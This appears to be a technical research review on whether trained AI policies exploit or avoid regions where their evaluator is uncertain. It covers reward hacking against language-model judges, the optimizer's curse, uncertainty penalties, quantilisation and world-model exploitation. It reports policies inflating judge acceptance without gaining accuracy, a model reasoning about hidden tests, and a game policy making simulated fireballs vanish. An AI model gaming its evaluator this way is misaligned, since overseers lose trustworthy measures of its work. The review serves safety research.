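# Can trained policies learn to steer toward regions where their evaluator is unsure?

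## Policies, evaluators and what it means to be unsure

Developers often train an AI model by having something else grade its outputs and then adjusting the model to raise the grades. The model being trained is the *policy*, a rule that gives each possible output a probability. The *evaluator* is whatever scores the outputs. It may be a human rater, a program that checks answers (a verifier), a language model acting as judge, or a network that predicts human preferences (a reward model). In games and robotics, it may be a learned simulator or an estimate of future reward (a value function). Evaluators make mistakes, and many are visibly unsure about some of what they score. Training may therefore push a policy toward outputs that its evaluator misjudges, or away from outputs that the evaluator is only unsure about. The claim that someone can train a policy to do this is modest. The claim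 that ordinary training does it is stronger, and the claim that a policy does it knowingly is stronger still.

An experiment on school arithmetic shows the basic pattern. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, answer word problems in a format that suppressed most of its step-by-step reasoning. The same model then judged each answer without seeing the solution, and training pushed it toward accepted answers and away from rejected ones. On 1,319 test problems, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%. Accuracy, measured against an answer key hidden from both policy and judge, was 21% before training and 20% after. The judge's *false-positive rate*, the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, rose from 65% to 91%. When Zhou instead rewarded matches with the answer key and changed nothing else, the inflation disappeared and accuracy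 rose by about three points.

### Training against a stand-in for quality

Training maximises a score, the *proxy reward*, in place of the quality the designers want, the *true reward*. Experimenters can rarely observe the true reward directly, so they approximate it with something more trustworthy than the proxy, such as Zhou's answer key or a stronger "gold" evaluator. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses gpt-oss-120b as its gold evaluator, a much larger model than the judges that trained the policies. All the policies ended near the top of their own judge's scale. Those trained with judges that reasoned before scoring had also improved by the gold evaluator's scores. The rest showed severe *reward hacking*, meaning that they had gained proxy reward by exploiting their judge's errors instead of doing the task. A related term, *overoptimization*,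 means training past the point where the true reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising.

In reinforcement learning, the policy samples outputs, the evaluator scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more probable. (Zhou used a related method, direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of accepted and rejected outputs.) Many of the experiments on language-model judges use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several outputs for one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. This gives successful outputs more weight when they are rare. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) uses groups of eight with pass-or-fail scores, so a lone accepted output gets a weight of about 2.5, while each of six accepted outputs gets about 0.5.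 GRPO therefore strongly reinforces a trick that fools the judge on a hard problem where honest attempts fail.

*Best-of-n selection* leaves the weights alone: the policy produces n outputs and the evaluator picks the one it scores highest.

Most training on human preferences adds a *KL penalty*, a cost that grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of its starting version. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the resulting goal as

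maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r is the proxy reward for output y to prompt x, π is the policy, π_ref its starting version, and β the price of moving. The penalty charges for distance whichever way the policy goes, so it carries no information about where the evaluator errs.

### How a reward model learns its scores

A reward model learns from comparisons. An annotator sees two outputs for one prompt and marks the better. The usual recipe, set out in *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, assumes that each output has a hidden score and that the probability of preferring y to y′ is

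σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over all pairs of a preferred output y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Because the formula uses only differences, adding ten to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a raw score has no absolute meaning.

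A comparison also doesn't show why the annotator preferred one output. Suppose an annotator prefers a long, cautious answer to a short one that omits a vital caveat. The label is consistent with a preference for caution, for caveats or for length, and only many varied comparisons can separate the three. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if all the rejected answers are obviously bad, the data may teach coarse preferences about format or refusal and little about subtle truthfulness.

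The weakness shows most on *out-of-distribution* outputs, which are unlike the evaluator's training data. The training comparisons barely constrain the scores of these outputs, so the network extrapolates from whatever features separated winners from losers in those comparisons. According to Wang and colleagues, strong optimisation makes such outputs more common because it pushes the policy into regions where the evaluator had little training data.

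Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, directly measured how much accuracy an evaluator loses on unfamiliar problems. Their evaluator scores each step of a solution by the estimated chance that the solution will end correctly. They trained it on visual mathematics problems but left out one geometry collection. Its errors centred on zero for new problems from a familiar source, but were much larger for the omitted geometry problems. The evaluator also overrated solutions when a weaker policy took over from the one used to make the training labels, which record how often that original policy went on to finish correctly. This bias appeared even on familiar problems and was larger on unfamiliar ones.

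### Doubt, noise and how to measure doubt

Suppose a hundred people compare two poems and split evenly. A reward model that has learned this will predict 50%. So may a reward model that has never met a poem. More data would change the second prediction and leave the first where it is. *Epistemic uncertainty* is the part that comes from a lack of relevant data and that more data would reduce. The rest is noise, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty. For a label Y, an input X and a range of plausible models θ, the two add up:

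Var[Y | X] = Var_θ(E[Y | X, θ]) + E_θ(Var[Y | X, θ]).

The first term measures how much plausible models differ in their average prediction, and is epistemic. The second measures the randomness that each model itself predicts. Preference data contain plenty of this randomness because the comparisons are noisy and come from annotators who differ from one another, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) stresses.

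The most common measure of epistemic uncertainty is *disagreement*, the spread of the scores that several evaluators give the same output. Experimenters train an ensemble of models that differ in their random starting point or their sample of training data, then take the standard deviation of the models' scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) treats a high value as a sign of extrapolation or poor coverage, and measures the variability of human annotations separately.

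Running full copies of a large model takes a lot of compute. *RewardUQ* tests versions that need less: twenty small scoring heads on top of one language model, or twenty variants of one model made by switching off random parts of it (dropout). A Bayesian alternative keeps a single scoring head, and its uncertainty grows when the model's internal representation of an output points in a direction that the training comparisons hardly covered. With pairwise training, each ensemble member can add its own constant to all its scores, so members that rank everything identically may still show a large spread unless training also centres their scores on zero.

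Language-model judges give a more direct measure of uncertainty by stating the probability that an answer is correct. In practice, how much doubt that probability represents depends on the threshold for accepting an answer. In an experiment from *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026), a judge gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic. The strictest setting accepted only answers above 0.98, so the judge rejected a correct answer that it had rated almost certainly right. A stated probability also doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of uncertainty, as the poems show.

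Repeated sampling can estimate a model's uncertainty without asking the model to state its confidence as a number. The experimenter asks the same question many times and counts how often the answers agree. Yue and Vance drew 32 answers per question from the model they were about to train and treated low agreement as a reason to abstain. This measures the policy's uncertainty. The evaluator's uncertainty may be different, and measuring it requires sampling the evaluator's verdicts.

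Some systems use measurements of uncertainty during training. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) describes one form of *escalation*, in which a stronger judge evaluates the pairs of outputs for which the reward model is most uncertain.

### Wrong and sure of it

Doubt and error are different properties of a score, and an evaluator can have either without the other. *RewardUQ* makes the crossing precise for reward models. Each output gets an interval, its score plus or minus a multiple of its uncertainty, and the model counts as confident about a pair when the two intervals do not overlap. The same division works for any evaluator:

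| | Evaluator sure | Evaluator unsure |
|---|---|---|
| **Score right** | A sound training signal | Needless doubt: a strict threshold rejects "Rome" |
| **Score wrong** | *Confident error*: three judges all accept a wrong sum | Visible error: the judges split over a wrong sum |

Uncertainty measures can catch errors where the evaluator shows doubt, though they also flag some correct judgments. By construction, they miss confident errors. Zhou gave the trained policy's answers to judges from three model families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma. All three accepted 581 of the wrong answers (55%), so their verdicts showed no disagreement on those answers. If the judges had made mistakes independently, all three would have accepted about 497. Repeated sampling can also miss confident errors. Yue and Vance found wrong answers that appeared in at least 20 of a model's 32 samples.

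Much therefore depends on how often the evaluator is measurably unsure when it makes large errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* explicitly assumes that the uncertainty bounds the size of the error. Where that assumption holds, *pessimism*, which lowers a score in proportion to its uncertainty, removes most of the incentive to exploit mistakes. The assumption fails when the evaluator is confidently wrong. Larger evaluators help only partly. In *RewardUQ*'s tests, increasing model size added confident correct predictions faster than it removed confident wrong ones, and the study attributes the diminishing returns to overconfidence in the larger models.

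### Three senses of steering

The word "steer" can describe three processes that make very different demands on the policy.

*Selection* requires the least of the policy, which need not represent the evaluator at all. Outputs that score well become more common because they scored well. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes reinforcement learning as strengthening whatever patterns of computation led to rewarded actions, and a pattern can be as simple as a reflex. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that a trained policy does not in general aim at reward, even though reward shaped it.

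Lyu and colleagues reduce selection for a flaw in a judge to its *exposure*, which is how often the starting policy produces the flawed pattern multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. If one answer in a hundred is a lone curly bracket and the judge accepts 60% of those, the exposure is 0.006, or about 1.5 rewarded brackets in a training step of 256 answers. A pattern that the starting policy never produces has an exposure of zero, however often the judge would accept it.

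Best-of-n is pure selection, because the policy doesn't change. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and let a judge choose one. With one candidate per problem, the share of programs the judge passed exceeded the share that passed hidden tests by 20 percentage points. With 16 candidates, the gap was 59 points, and the chosen programs were hardly better than with one.

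*Feature-dependent behaviour* is a stronger case. The policy learns to act differently on inputs or outputs that share a feature the evaluator handles badly, and it continues to do so after the evaluator is removed. Yue and Vance's policies learned to answer "I don't know" to questions about the capitals of former states, a category their judges were unsure about, and did the same on new questions with no judge present. This behaviour reflects the evaluator's weakness, but the policy doesn't need to represent that an evaluator exists.

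*Deliberate steering* requires the policy to represent its evaluator and choose outputs based on what it believes about that evaluator. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this disposition *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) describe a model with an impossible coding task that reasons about hidden tests that might run after it submits, in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog.

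Testing a policy on new questions without the evaluator shows whether training selected particular outputs or taught the policy to depend on certain features. Yue and Vance measured how much more often a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy it had trained than other judges did. The difference was 34 percentage points on the training questions and 3 on new ones, so the policies had mostly memorised individual mistakes. The refusals about former states, however, carried over almost completely to new questions.

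Carrying over does not show deliberation, because a habit carries over too. A better test is to change the policy's beliefs about its evaluator while keeping the task the same. Deliberate steering should change with those beliefs, while a habit should persist. Højmark and colleagues run this kind of test by fine-tuning two copies of a model on documents that imply opposite grader preferences, then comparing the copies' behaviour. Reading the model's written reasoning is a weaker test, since a model can act on such beliefs without writing them down. Testing for deliberate steering toward uncertainty would require documents that change the model's beliefs about where the grader is unsure, rather than about what the grader likes.

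All three processes can lead toward uncertainty or away from it, depending largely on the scoring rule. Yue and Vance scored an accepted answer 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had the higher expected score only when acceptance was more likely than not. Under the strict threshold, an unsure judge rejected many correct answers, and the policies trained with it stopped answering questions on the subject. At its default threshold of 0.5, the same judge accepted 70–80% of the untrained policies' answers, many of them wrong, and the policies trained with it learned to answer everything.

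## Why maximising an estimated score favours poorly measured options

Suppose a developer wants the best of 100 candidate answers, all of which are actually worth zero. The evaluator's errors are normally distributed and average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for 90 of the answers and 1.0 for the other ten, which are of an unfamiliar kind. On average, the highest score will be about 0.49 among the 90 and about 1.54 among the ten. A developer who takes the top-scoring answer will pick one of the ten poorly measured ones about 97% of the time, and will overestimate the chosen answer's value by about 1.5 on average.

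Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Estimates can be right on average for every option and still be too high for the option that wins, because errors that raise an option's score make it more likely to win. In their simplest case, where three options have the same true value and the same error spread of 1, the winner's score is too high by 0.85 on average. The excess shrinks when the true values differ, since the best option then tends to win because of its value, but it shrinks slowly. When the true values are one unit apart, the best option wins 73% of the time, and the winner's score is still too high by 0.54 on average. That figure comes from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper and is more than twice the one they first published.

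Measuring an option precisely can even make it less likely to be selected. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, imagines ten bidders who each estimate the value of the same item, with the highest estimate winning. A bidder who knows the value exactly wins only when all nine others guess too low, which happens about once in 500 contests. A pass mark can also select for error, even when there are no competing options. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that makes a system worse by e, when the measurement noise also has spread e. About one in six such changes will look like an improvement, and the measurement overestimates those by 1.53e on average.

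The errors don't have to be random. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a straight-line model predicts past outcomes accurately and with good calibration. The model's highest prediction is at the far end of the range, where data are sparse, and the treatment it recommends there achieves nothing. An evaluator's average accuracy is therefore weak evidence about its accuracy on the option it scores highest.

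Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy pulls every estimate toward a prior expectation, and pulls noisier estimates more strongly. If true values in the first example vary around zero with a spread of τ, the corrected estimate is the score multiplied by τ²/(τ² + σ²), where σ is the spread of the error. With τ = 0.5, the best raw score averages about 1.72 among the ten poorly measured options and 1.33 among the 90 well-measured ones. The correction multiplies these by 0.2 and 0.86 respectively, giving 0.34 and 1.15, so the winner now usually comes from the well-measured group. This works because the developer knows which scores are noisy, but a standard reward model outputs only one number per answer, with no indication of how noisy it is.

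### The same bias in training with a KL penalty

Training doesn't pick a single winner but spreads probability over many outputs. For one prompt, the KL-penalised goal is again to maximise

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Now define a candidate policy π\* that multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(r(y)/β), then divides by the total, Z, so that the probabilities sum to one. Substituting π\* into the goal turns it into

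β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is zero when π equals π\* and negative otherwise. The optimum is therefore π\*, which is the starting probability times exp(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose each score is the true value plus an independent normal error ε with spread σ. The error multiplies an output's weight by exp(ε/β), and the average of that factor is

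E[exp(ε/β)] = exp(σ²/2β²).

On average, evaluator errors multiply an output's weight by more than 1 even though the errors themselves average zero, because the exponential raises the weight of overrated outputs more than it lowers the weight of underrated ones. At β = 0.5, overrating an output by 1 multiplies its weight by 7.4, and underrating it by 1 multiplies its weight by 0.14. These factors average about 3.8.

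In this example, all outputs have the same true value, but σ is 1 in one region and 0.2 everywhere else. The policy starts with 10% of its probability in the σ = 1 region.

| β | Average weight factor, σ = 1 | Average weight factor, σ = 0.2 | Region's share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.02 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.08 | 43% |
| 0.25 | 2,981 | 1.38 | over 99% |

Halving β quadruples the exponent, so the shift goes from mild to nearly total as the penalty weakens. The policy also favours overrated outputs within each region, which raises the average error there to σ²/β. At β = 0.5, that is 2 points in the poorly measured region and 0.08 elsewhere. The policy's average score rises by about 0.9, but its true reward doesn't change.

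These figures are averages over many independent errors, and a small region may not contain enough of them. At β = 0.25, most of the extra weight comes from outputs whose errors are near +4, and errors that large occur about once in 30,000 draws. In a region with only 100 equally likely outputs, the largest error would typically be about 2.5 and the weight factor around 300, which in this example is still enough to give the region most of the probability. But the formula describes the result of perfect optimisation, and a real training run must sample an overrated output before it can reinforce it.

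The assumption that errors are independent is more doubtful. A reward model that overvalues length will overrate long answers as a group. When a whole region shares one error, the policy moves toward the region if the error is positive and away from it if the error is negative. At β = 0.5, a shared error of +1 again raises the region's probability from 10% to 43%, while a shared error of −1 cuts it to 1.4%. These average 22%, so a poorly measured region would still gain over many runs with freshly trained evaluators, though the policy may abandon it in any single run.

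Averaging the scores of several evaluators reduces only the errors they don't share. Arbuzov calculates that averaging 12 judges whose biases correlate at 0.9 reduces bias about as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would. The random noise in the average falls to 0.29 of one judge's, so the panel looks much more reliable than it is.

### A bonus or a penalty for uncertainty

An evaluator could report a range of possible rewards for each output instead of a single score. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) ask which single number training should then use. They derive two answers for an output whose possible rewards have mean μ and spread σ.

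One comes from averaging over the unknown reward. The optimal policy weights outputs by exp(r/β), so the calculation averages exp(r/β) over the possible rewards and converts the result back into a reward, which gives β log E[exp(r/β)]. The other imagines an adversary who picks the reward distribution that hurts the policy most, but who pays β times the KL divergence from the evaluator's own distribution. The worst case is −β log E[exp(−r/β)]. If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution, the two effective rewards are

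μ + σ²/2β and μ − σ²/2β.

Substituting the first of these into exp(·/β) gives the factor exp(σ²/2β²) again. So, on average, training against one evaluator with independent errors is like training on the true reward plus an unintended bonus for uncertainty.

Both formulas use the same evidence about the rewards, so that evidence can't determine the sign. The sign depends on how the designers want to treat uncertainty. A bonus encourages the policy to explore options that might have a high reward, and a penalty guards against the policy finding the evaluator's mistakes. With μ = 0 everywhere and β = 0.5, the region in the table keeps a 10% share when μ is used alone. The bonus raises that share to 43%, and the penalty lowers it to 1.6%.

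Hahami and colleagues favour the uncertainty penalty as a defence against reward hacking and show that several rules for combining reward models are special cases of it. They use the same β for the KL penalty and the adversary only for simplicity, since the two play different roles. They also stress that σ has to track the evaluator's actual epistemic uncertainty, so the penalty does not guard against errors where that uncertainty is low.

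### When nothing marks the bad scores

The calculations so far give each error a known distribution. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) ask what an agent can achieve when it doesn't know where the errors are. They start from a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states, and its current state and action determine the probability of each next state. Every state has a true reward between 0 and 1. They add a corruption function, which converts each state's true reward into the reward the agent observes. The two may match in most states. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes the maximum reward there whatever the true reward is.

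This is called a *corrupt reward Markov decision process*, and failure is measured by *regret*, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than an agent with full knowledge of the world would.

Their first theorem is a "no free lunch" result. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, where a state with true reward 0.9 instead has true reward 0.1, and the corruption function changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds. Its total true rewards in the two worlds always add up to the number of time steps, so it can't do well in both. Similarly, the robot can't tell from its observations alone whether the high reward in the shower or the high reward for baking cakes is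 a fault.

That result is unsurprising, since it assumes no limits on corruption. The second theorem holds under conditions much more favourable to the agent: at most a few states are corrupt, the agent can reach every state and stay there, and high true rewards are common. Everitt and colleagues compare an agent that maximises observed reward with a Bayesian agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward. In a class of worlds they construct, both agents have an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, the regret is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

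The Bayesian agent fails because it prefers some state after observing them all. Another world in the class produces the same observations, but in that world the preferred state is corrupt and has almost no true reward, while a state that appeared to have low reward has the maximum. Smith and Winkler's correction avoids this failure only because it uses prior information about which estimates are noisy. Both theorems concern the worst world in a class, so they show that no guarantee is possible without more information, but they don't show that such worlds are common.

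In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has no other observations that could reveal an inflated reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states when at most q are corrupt. In the second case, a majority vote always gives the true reward.

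### Choosing at random among good options

An agent without extra observations can still protect itself by maximising less hard. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed *quantilisation*, in which an agent chooses at random from the top fraction of options instead of taking the single best. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presented this as an alternative to maximisation that tolerates errors in the goal.

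Everitt and colleagues apply this to corrupt rewards. Suppose a world has 10,000 states, at most ten of them corrupt, and high rewards are as common as in their friendly conditions. Their agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least 0.968, picks one at random and stays there. At least 316 states qualify, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most 3.2%. The expected true reward is then at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94, and the regret is at most about 0.06. An agent that maximises observed reward could get almost no true reward in the same world, because it would choose a corrupt state if that state's inflated reward were the highest.

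Their gridworld experiments show the same effect at a small scale. One corrupt tile displays a reward of 1 but has a true reward of 0, and four other tiles have a true reward of 0.9. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, earned an average observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of only 0.01. The quantilisers earned similar observed rewards and true rewards of 0.67 to 0.77, with large differences between runs. With only one good tile, their true reward fell to between 0.05 and 0.38, depending on the threshold. Random choice helps more when good options outnumber corrupt ones by a wider margin.

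Other kinds of randomness don't give the same protection. Suppose one action leads to a good state with an observed reward just below 1, and many other actions lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1. A softmax policy, which chooses actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their estimated value, will spend nearly all its time in the corrupt state because so many actions lead there. A quantiliser that chooses between the two *states* chooses each one half the time. The optimal policy under a KL penalty is also a softmax, weighted by the starting policy, so it has the same weakness wherever the starting policy has many ways of producing one flawed pattern.

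A language model can't list all its possible outputs, but it can sample from its starting policy and keep the top-scoring fraction q. No output then becomes more than 1/q times as probable as it was. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* explains Taylor's proof that no other policy scores higher under the same limit on how much any option's probability may rise.

The cap protects against rare mistakes but does little about a broad region of noisy scores. The poorly measured region in the table holds 10% of the starting probability. A quantiliser that keeps the top 10% of outputs would draw about 38% of them from that region, and one that keeps the top 1% would draw nearly all of them from it.

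### Heavy-tailed errors

With normal errors, the KL penalty discourages the policy from seeking extreme scores. This protection can fail when errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any decaying exponential. The average of exp(ε/β) is then infinite for every β, so the formula behind the table no longer gives a finite answer.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, another policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. It does this by producing extreme scores slightly more often. For example, suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, so scores above 1,000 occur once in a billion outputs. Making them occur once in 100 outputs adds more than 10 to the average score, with a KL divergence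 of only about 0.15. Making scores above a million occur once in 100,000 outputs also adds more than 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.0003. If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, adding 10 to the average would require a KL divergence of at least 50. When the extreme scores come from errors, the policy's true reward hardly changes, because almost all outputs stay the same.

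Kwa and colleagues also prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises true quality without bound. The optimizer's curse still inflates the policy's score above its true quality, but the policy does improve.

This reassurance depends heavily on independence, as one of their counterexamples shows. Suppose true quality is normally distributed with a spread of 1. Outputs within one unit of the average get scores with an error spread of 2, and all other outputs get scores with no error. Scores are unbiased at every level of quality. Yet as the required score rises, the outputs that reach it come almost entirely from the badly measured middle, where true quality is at most one unit above average.

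It is unclear whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues tested two open models on tens of thousands of random or generated token sequences, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed in most tests. They also searched for adversarial sequences, but these scored only a little higher and were so improbable that using the best one 1% of the time would add about 13 to the KL divergence while raising the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences and measured scores rather than errors.

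Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, created heavy tails by raising a reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs, which leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged. As the policy moved away from its starting version under a KL penalty, its proxy reward kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. In another experiment, the heavy tail came from the reward model's own weaknesses. The reward model received the policy's raw tokens without the prompt, a set-up in which nonsense can earn very high scores. The KL-penalised policy again gained proxy reward while a separate reward model's score rose and then fell.

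Their alternative is a Rényi penalty, which raises the ratio between new and old probabilities to a power α before averaging it. This penalises a huge increase in the probability of a few outputs much more heavily. In both experiments, the independent score rose and levelled off instead of collapsing. As α grows without limit, the penalty depends only on the largest ratio, which a quantiliser caps, and the optimal policy becomes a quantiliser. Best-of-n selection also has a cap, since it can't make any output more than n times as probable. These caps limit how far scores can inflate, but they don't guarantee quality. Kwa and colleagues show that if errors are independent of true quality and have much heavier tails, then as the score threshold rises, the outputs that clear it end up no better on average than the starting policy's.

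### Error variance and perceived doubt

In all these derivations, σ is the spread of the evaluator's actual errors, which matches its apparent uncertainty only if the evaluator is well calibrated on the outputs being scored. Selection alone is enough to produce the effect, even if the policy has no information about σ. The derivations predict that a policy will tend to move toward outputs where the evaluator's errors are independent and variable, but they give no reason to think that the policy detects uncertainty.

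Whether a policy is drawn to high-variance regions also depends on how the evaluator scores. Suppose a judge gives each answer a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, and two regions contain only wrong answers. The judge accepts half the answers in the first region and all of them in the second. At β = 0.5, each accepted answer has its weight multiplied by 7.4, so the first region's weight grows by a factor of 4.2 on average and the second's by 7.4. The policy shifts more toward the second region, even though the judge's verdicts vary most in the first and not at all in the second. With pass-or-fail rewards, errors on wrong answers can only raise the score, so the pull on the policy depends on the false-positive rate and is stronger where the judge is confidently wrong than where it is split.

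## Experiments with learned simulators and game-playing networks

Robotics and games researchers often train a policy inside a simulator fitted to recorded experience, because real trials are slow, costly or dangerous. This learned simulator, or *world model*, predicts the state that follows each action and often the reward as well. It can therefore evaluate a whole course of action, and the policy's proxy reward is the total reward, or *return*, that it predicts. Researchers call it *model exploitation* when a policy earns a high predicted return because of the simulator's mistakes.

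### How a policy finds a simulator's mistakes

Developers first record transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state, and fit the simulator to them. The policy then acts in the simulator, which uses each predicted state as the starting point for the next prediction. After a batch of these simulated runs, or *rollouts*, an update makes the actions with high predicted return more likely. The update reinforces both good actions and actions that scored well only because a prediction was wrong.

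The new policy spends more time where the simulator's mistakes raised its score and less where they lowered it. It also reaches states that the recordings barely cover, where predictions are worse, and each wrongly predicted state becomes the input to the next prediction. A fixed simulator repeats the same mistake every time, whereas a failed attempt in the real environment would soon lower the estimate.

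*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a simulator exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that is actually better. The paper proves that, for problems with finitely many states and actions, every simulator is exploitable unless it ranks all policies in their true order or rates them all the same. A simulator that wrongly rates some policies as equal, but not all, must therefore also reverse some pair. The result holds even among nearly optimal policies. The paper also shows that for every such reversal, some faulty reward function would reverse the same two policies in an accurate simulator, so every case of model exploitation has a counterpart in reward hacking.

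The theorem doesn't say that training will find a reversed pair, or that the reversal will be large. A second result limits its size. Let δ be the largest error in the simulator's next-state probabilities, and let γ be the discount factor, so that a reward one step later counts γ times as much. The effective planning horizon is then H = 1/(1 − γ). If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, rearranging the paper's formula gives the largest possible reversal as

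ε = H(H − 1) / (H − 1 + 1/δ).

With δ at 1% and a horizon of 10 steps, one policy can look better than another by at most 0.83 points out of a possible 10 while actually being worse by the same amount. With a horizon of 100 steps, the limit is about 50 points out of 100. A small error per step can therefore become a large one over a long plan, which is why many developers keep their rollouts short.

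### The policy that put out fireballs

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a policy entirely inside a learned copy of a video game. In the game, monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the player tries to survive for up to 2,100 time steps. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games by a player that acted at random. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next frame's numbers and whether the player would die. An evolutionary algorithm then searched for the policy that survived longest in the learned copy.

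In early experiments, the policy found exploits in the simulator that don't exist in the real game. In some games, it moved in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing at all. When a fireball did begin to form, the policy sometimes moved in a way that made it vanish.

The policy was a single layer of 1,088 weights, far too simple to hold beliefs about a simulator, so selection alone must have produced this behaviour. But the policy had unusual access to its evaluator, because its inputs included the hidden state of the prediction network, which the simulator uses to compute what happens next. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to letting a player read the game engine's memory.

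They also varied the simulator's *temperature*, which sets how random its predictions are, and tested each resulting policy in the real game. The scores are average survival times:

| Temperature | Learned game | Real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random policy | – | 210 |

At the temperature in the first row, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the policy did, so almost any policy would have earned a near-perfect score. That row therefore isn't evidence of steering, although it looks like the most extreme exploitation. The monsters' failure to fire may also explain the almost identical scores at 0.50. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence because they depended on how the policy moved, but Ha and Schmidhuber don't count how often the fireballs vanished.

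Raising the temperature closed the gap between simulated and real scores, then reversed it. An exploit that relies on one predicted sequence of events stops working when the simulator often produces a different one. But the added randomness also affects places where the simulator was accurate, and at a temperature of 1.30 the learned game was so hard that the policy's real score fell again.

### Charging the policy for uncertainty

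A more selective remedy is pessimism. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, developed a version for *offline* reinforcement learning, where the policy learns from a fixed set of recordings and gathers no new experience. They train several networks, each of which predicts the next state and reward as a normal distribution with its own spread. The policy then maximises the return from a penalised reward,

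r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ · u(s, a),

where r̂ is the predicted reward for taking action a in state s, u is the widest spread that any of the networks predicts, and λ is the price of uncertainty.

The argument for this starts from a single wrong prediction, which matters only if the predicted next state is worth more or less than the real one. The discounted sum of these differences in value along the simulated path is exactly the gap between simulated and real return. If u is never smaller than the error in the next-state prediction, and λ is large enough to convert that error into lost return, then no policy's penalised return can exceed its real return. A policy with a high penalised return must therefore have a high real return too. Yu and colleagues prove that the policy that maximises penalised return does at least as well as any other policy, minus an amount that grows with the uncertainty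 along that other policy's path.

The full guarantee requires a large penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, one wrong transition can affect up to 100 points of future reward, so λ is 99 in theory. A 1% error in the next-state probabilities then reduces the reward by 0.99 points, nearly all that is available in that step. In practice, Yu and colleagues tune λ by experiment, and they acknowledge that their u is not guaranteed to exceed the true error. It is calculated from the spread that each network predicts, so it doesn't directly measure disagreement between networks. Like other uncertainty measures, it stays low when the networks are confident but wrong.

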